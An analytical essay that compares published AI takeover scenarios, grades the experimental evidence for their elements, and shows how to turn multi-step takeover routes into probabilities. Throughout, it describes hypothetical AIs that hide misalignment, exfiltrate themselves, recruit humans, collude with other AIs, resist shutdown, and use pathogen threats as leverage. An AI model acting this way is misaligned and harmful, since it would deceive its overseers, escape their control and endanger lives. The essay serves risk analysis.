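Bargains and threats would work poorly on an AI that overestimates its chance of takeover. An AI that knows its chance is close to zero should accept an offer of a guaranteed 5 per cent of future resources. One that mistakenly puts its chance at 20 per cent should refuse if it values all resources equally, and it may attack. Taylor therefore wants more attention to *option control*, which means limiting what an AI can do rather than shaping its goals. Tighter permissions would help against a foolish AI and might also prepare people for a competent one.

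A failed takeover could warn people in time to prevent a successful one. It could also kill a great many people, since an AI could release a pathogen without knowing how to rule afterwards. It is also unclear how long AIs would keep making clumsy attempts. In a fast takeoff, models might go from bad plans to good ones within months, leaving people little time to learn from the failures.

### The ending the forecasters recommend

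In *AI 2040* (July 2026), Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues describe what they think should happen, which they distinguish from what they think will happen. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments delay it until 2040.

The two countries make their deal in 2029. All AI research becomes public, which lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders, and governments deliberately enter a standoff of "mutually assured compute destruction", a phrase modelled on nuclear deterrence. According to Rodriguez and Cox, people spend the cautious decade that follows solving alignment, spreading the technology's power widely and keeping the process reversible. Growth barely pauses in the scenario, and the average person becomes about 200 times as rich over the 2030s, doubling their wealth roughly every 16 months.

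The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* treats both endings of *AI 2027* as failures. It argues that people are unlikely to keep effective control of superintelligence if the race continues. If a company aligned its AI, a tiny group or even one person might control the world's only superintelligences for some months, and could use them to take over. *AI 2040* compares its preferred course, Plan A, with four others, B, C, D and S, which represent the main ways the United States could respond.

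Only the decision to adopt Plan A is a recommendation. The rest is a prediction of what would follow, so readers can question each later step as they would in a takeover story. One of the deal's strengths is its timing. Governments negotiate before a misaligned AI has weapons or allies to bargain with, so they don't have to give away three quarters of space.

One reader doubted the politics of the deal, arguing that most politicians treat AI and China as separate problems and that a government frightened enough to make this deal would probably take over the AI companies as well. The United States once banned alcohol, so it is capable of drastic measures. If the reader is right, a deal might still delay superintelligence, but a few governments would control the technology instead of dozens of companies. That would bring back the concentration of power that Plan A is supposed to prevent.

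## Which elements recur, and what agreement between authors shows

The stories end very differently, though most begin alike. The table tracks ten elements across six of the stories. "Partly" means that an element plays a small part, or that somebody prepares for it but doesn't carry it out.

| Story | Automated AI research | US–China race | Reasoning people can't read | Hidden misalignment | Exfiltration | Human recruits | Cooperation between AIs | Biological attack | Robots | Human extinction |
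|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mukobi | Yes | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | No | Story stops first |
| Clymer | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | No |
| *AI 2027*, race ending | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Rogue Replication Timeline* | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | Partly | No |
| The Sable story | Partly | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
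| AI Futures Project story | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No |

Two of the partial biological attacks involve terrorists. In the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, a group uses a few copies of Agent-2 to design a pathogen and hold millions of people to ransom, but poor laboratory equipment delays the group for months. In the AI Futures Project story, Agent-4 has terrorist groups start making viruses, then uses the threat to get a better deal.

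In all six stories, the AI hides its misalignment and recruits humans. We learn little from the agreement on hidden misalignment, because an AI that had the aims its developers intended, or that announced its bad ones, would be unlikely to get as far as a takeover plot. The agreement on human recruits is more informative, because a takeover doesn't by definition require them, yet every author concluded that an AI needs people to do things for it, at least for a while.

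Nearly all the stories include automated research, unreadable reasoning and exfiltration. They differ on whether AIs cooperate with one another, whether the AI uses disease, how much it needs robots and whether anyone survives. Other elements appear in only one story, such as Clymer's mirror-life mould, the virus Sable uses to make people want its help, and the tests in which Agent-4 and Elara-3 judge each other.

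The authors agree most about the early stages, which resemble things companies already do, and least about the late stages, where they have to guess what a superhuman AI would choose.

### Where the stories come from

The six stories are not six independent opinions, because the *Rogue Replication Timeline* and the AI Futures Project story both start from *AI 2027* and so share its automated research, its race and its unreadable reasoning. Of the other four, only one has AIs that cooperate with one another, and only two have a full US–China race.

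To collect ideas for the plot of the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, its author had also compared four earlier stories in which AIs get loose, including Clymer's and Mukobi's. The comparison described how the stories differed and did not try to judge which was most plausible.

Many of the same people also advised several projects. The AI Futures Project's *About Us* page lists reviewers of *AI 2027*, including Alvin Ånestrand, who wrote the *Rogue Replication Timeline*, and Samuel Hammond, who wrote *AI and Leviathan*. Ryan Greenblatt and Daan Juijn commented on both *AI 2027* and the later AI Futures Project story. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, had worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work.

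The overlap extends to people who assess the danger. Cotra, Carlsmith and Karnofsky all reviewed *AI 2027*. Nikola Jurkovic co-wrote its timelines forecast and later helped review Anthropic's risk report for METR. These connections don't make their judgments wrong. Reviewers also need not agree with what they review, and Gary Marcus, a well-known sceptic of short timelines, reviewed *AI 2027* too.

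The AI Futures Project also offered $2,500 for a high-quality alternative scenario and named three earlier works that would have met its standard: Clymer's story, *AI and Leviathan*, and *A history of the future, 2025-2040*. The last two describe much slower change, so the prize did not simply reward imitation, but writers could still see from the list what the best-known group in the field considered good.

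The tabletop exercises are a less obvious common source. The group had run more than 30 when it wrote the page. Each starts in April 2027 of the *AI 2027* plot, when an American company has just automated coding and China has stolen the model. The games therefore aren't evidence that automated research, a race or a theft is likely, because the organisers build all three into the starting point. Later events are slightly better evidence. Cyberattacks occur in every game, Taiwan is invaded in some, and a few end in world war. The AI can turn out to be misaligned or to follow human intentions, depending on the game.

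### How much agreement is worth

Agreement between stories is weaker evidence when they share an origin, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a writer includes an element 80 per cent of the time if it belongs to the real danger and 40 per cent of the time if it doesn't. A reader who is 20 per cent confident that the element belongs should be 33 per cent confident after reading one story that includes it. After three such stories by writers who hadn't read one another, the reader should be 67 per cent confident. If the second and third writers copied the element from the first, the figure stays at 33 per cent.

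Real writers fall between these cases. They borrow from one another, but they also think about what they borrow and sometimes reject it. A variation is most informative where it departs from the original, because its author had to make a choice there. Both variations on *AI 2027* let Agent-4 out of the company, and humanity survives in both.

Others made similar changes. MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), which appeared within days of the scenario, predicted worse information security, more rogue agents and more anger and confusion about whether AIs are persons. The *Rogue Replication Timeline* includes all three. In *A Possible Future Decentralized AGI Proliferation*, a forum writer says the *Rogue Replication Timeline* closely resembled a post they were already working on. This is some evidence that readers of *AI 2027* independently noticed the same gap, although they had all read the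 same story and could easily have found other stories about escaped AIs.

Authors may also agree because they know the same facts. AI companies say they want to automate research, and the United States restricts exports of AI chips to China. Anyone writing about the near future would probably include both. This is a better reason for agreement than copying, but the facts are the same evidence however many authors use them. A second author who draws the same conclusion from them mainly checks the first author's reasoning.

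Automated research has the best support of the ten elements because METR measured a speed-up at Anthropic, which is good evidence independent of the stories. No similar measurement supports the later elements, such as a secret bargain between AIs.

The stories also agree partly because writers choose plots that are easier to tell. In the online notes to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky and Soares explain that they chose their setup because it was plausible and easy to write. They deliberately made Sable's expansion slower and easier to understand than other courses they considered plausible. Steven made a similar choice when he let his treaty hold. If other writers do the same, quick or confusing takeovers will be rare in stories however likely they are in reality.

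Retelling a story can show which elements it needs. AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains the changes made for a 40-minute video. Some simplified the plot, and others made Sable more like current systems, which don't reason in raw numerical vectors as the book's Sable does. If the plot works without this ability, then a takeover doesn't require it, and five of the six stories may include it because it makes hiding easier to explain.

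### Twelve scenarios from 130 works

A search well beyond this circle of writers found a different mix of outcomes. For *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), all at Apollo Research, reviewed 130 works from universities, think tanks and government agencies. They searched for works on the implications of future AI progress and added some that those works cited.

Stix and colleagues counted a passage as a scenario if it narrated the events that led to an outcome or gave a highly detailed argument for how an AI could cause it. The passage also had to fit at least one of four definitions of loss of control, including those in the EU's code of practice and the International AI Safety Report. They found 40 such scenarios. Only 12 were *concrete*, meaning that they described the outcome in enough detail for Stix and colleagues to estimate its economic cost, either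 by matching it to a published estimate for a similar disaster or by making a rough calculation.

Four of the 12 end in human extinction. Two involve damage to critical infrastructure and two involve engineered pandemics. The others involve a large war, a cybersecurity incident, economic disruption and the manipulation of people.

The scenarios all involve large-scale harm, with estimated costs from about $30 billion to $550 trillion. Even the lowest estimate is about 20 times the threshold that Stix and colleagues took from an American government risk assessment, which counts a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it costs about $1.4 billion in today's money. Stix and colleagues therefore think that writers use "loss of control" for something much worse than an AI agent that deletes a database or buys something without permission. They call such small failures "deviation".

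They call the eight scenarios short of extinction "bounded" loss of control, because people could eventually contain the damage, though perhaps with heavy losses. In one, "CyberChain Reaction" by Kalra and Boudreaux, an AI locks administrators out of critical systems, and hospitals and ports nearly stop working. People take the systems offline, the AI resists removal, and recovery is slow. None of the six stories in the table ends with people simply repairing the damage and carrying on.

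The test of concreteness depends more on how a scenario ends than on how it gets there. A thinly argued scenario could pass if it ended in extinction, which is easy to price, and Stix and colleagues acknowledge that this may have distorted their results. Mukobi's story would probably fail because it stops before ALICE states its demands. The ending of the AI Futures Project story would also be hard to price, since nobody knows what three quarters of space is worth.

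Their graph has one axis for severity and another for persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the harm. Because the scenarios rarely included enough detail about persistence, Stix and colleagues used the same cost estimate for both axes. Readers therefore can't use the graph to tell a severe disaster that ends quickly from a milder one that lasts for years.

They sorted the scenarios by outcome because the causes overlapped and cascaded too much to separate consistently. The 12 scenarios therefore show a lot about which kinds of disaster worry researchers, but much less about whether researchers agree on how an AI would cause one.

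Two papers cast doubt on the assumption, shared by all six takeover stories, that loss of control comes from a misaligned AI taking over. Stix and colleagues argue that once people have given AI enough access and authority, an ordinary malfunction could cause a loss of control without any misalignment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) goes further, defining control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them. People can lose that ability because AI disrupts the systems they depend on, even if no AI gains control of anything. Takeover stories leave out such cases by definition, so agreement among them can't show how much of the total danger comes from takeover.

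### What experiments add

Experiments on real models could provide evidence that doesn't depend on what authors have read. Uuk and colleagues graded such evidence in their October 2026 review, but they drew their list of eight properties from theoretical writing about the danger. Carlsmith, Dung and Bengio are among its sources, and all three also appear on Stix and colleagues' graph. So the choice of what to test still depends on much the same group of thinkers.

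Three of the reviewers independently scored each study on whether it measured the right property, whether it covered the whole of that property, and whether its result would hold outside the experiment. They settled differences by majority vote. If a study scored "insufficient" on any of these, they called its evidence speculative, whatever it had found. Studies whose scores mostly called for caution counted as weak evidence for or against a property, and those that mostly scored well counted as strong evidence.

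| What happens in the stories | Closest property in the review | Judgment | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI hides its aims | Strategic deception | Weakly plausible | Seven assessments, but in artificial settings |
| Training rewards the wrong behaviour | Reward hacking | Weakly plausible | Two studies agree, but the behaviour was rare |
| The AI resists shutdown | Self-preservation | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
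| The AI wins people over | Persuasion | Weakly plausible | Few studies or narrow experiments |
| The AI copies itself | Autonomous replication | Speculative | Two studies point in opposite directions |
| The AI knows when people are testing it | Situational awareness | Weakly implausible | The most rigorous study found evidence against it |

The other two properties, agency and goal misgeneralisation (learning a goal that fits the training but not the developer's intention), are also weakly plausible. No study scored well on whether its result would hold in the real world.

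These labels depend heavily on the scoring rules. Situational awareness becomes "highly implausible" under stricter scoring and could become "weakly plausible" under more generous scoring. The main difficulty is that a model may recite facts about itself memorised in training without using them to understand its situation. Uuk and colleagues chose some studies for their influence, which may have favoured evidence of the risk, because striking results attract more attention than null results. Even so, the evidence for most properties was weak.

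The review's judgment on situational awareness may also be out of date, because the models it covers predate the attack on Hugging Face and the dispute over whether newer models behave well only because they recognise tests.

Exfiltration is the clearest case of the stories agreeing more than the evidence does. Five of the six include it, but the two studies of self-replication contradict each other. The review includes no evidence on some other elements, since laboratory tests of models can't show whether China and the United States will race or how quickly factories can build robots.

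### From steps to a probability

Uuk and colleagues do not combine their eight judgments into an overall figure. According to the theories they drew on, the properties are necessary for a takeover, but nobody has shown that they are sufficient or validated a model of how they work together. Anyone who tries to estimate a probability from a plot has the same problem.

The numbers in this example are illustrative. Suppose a takeover needs six steps: AI automates research, the AI is misaligned, it hides its misalignment, it secures resources that people can't take away, it gains the means to overpower people, and it succeeds in using them. If each step has a 70 per cent chance and the steps are independent, the route has about a 12 per cent chance (0.7^6). With three such independent routes, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 31 per cent (1 − 0.882^3).

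Neither independence assumption is realistic. The steps of a single route tend to succeed or fail together, because an AI good enough to automate research is probably also better at hiding, planning and persuading. Suppose there are two equally likely worlds, one where AI is very capable and each step has a 90 per cent chance of success, and another where each step has a 50 per cent chance. The average for each step is still 70 per cent, but the chance of completing all six steps rises from 12 to 27 per cent. An AI that has completed five steps is probably in the first world, so its chance of completing the sixth is about 88 per cent.

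The 12 per cent figure would be right if each 70 per cent estimate assumed that the earlier steps had happened. The mistake is to estimate each step separately and then multiply. This mistake can also make the danger look too large, because success at one step can make the next harder. For example, an AI that escapes openly may frighten governments into shutting down the datacentres it needs.

The routes also overlap, since disease, robots and dependence are different ways to finish plots that usually begin with automated research and hidden misalignment. Suppose the routes share the first four steps but not the last two, and every step again has an independent 70 per cent chance. The shared steps all succeed 24 per cent of the time. When they do, at least one of the three endings works 87 per cent of the time, so the total chance of a takeover is 21 per cent, compared with 31 per cent if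 the routes shared no steps.

In this example, correlation between steps therefore raises the estimate, and overlap between routes lowers it. Applying both corrections gives about 34 per cent. This is close to the original 31 per cent only by coincidence, and slightly different assumptions would give a very different answer.

The overlap also affects which precautions help most. If the steps are independent and the three routes share their first four, halving the chance of any one shared step halves the total probability, from 21 to about 10 per cent. Completely blocking one of the three endings lowers it only to 18 per cent.
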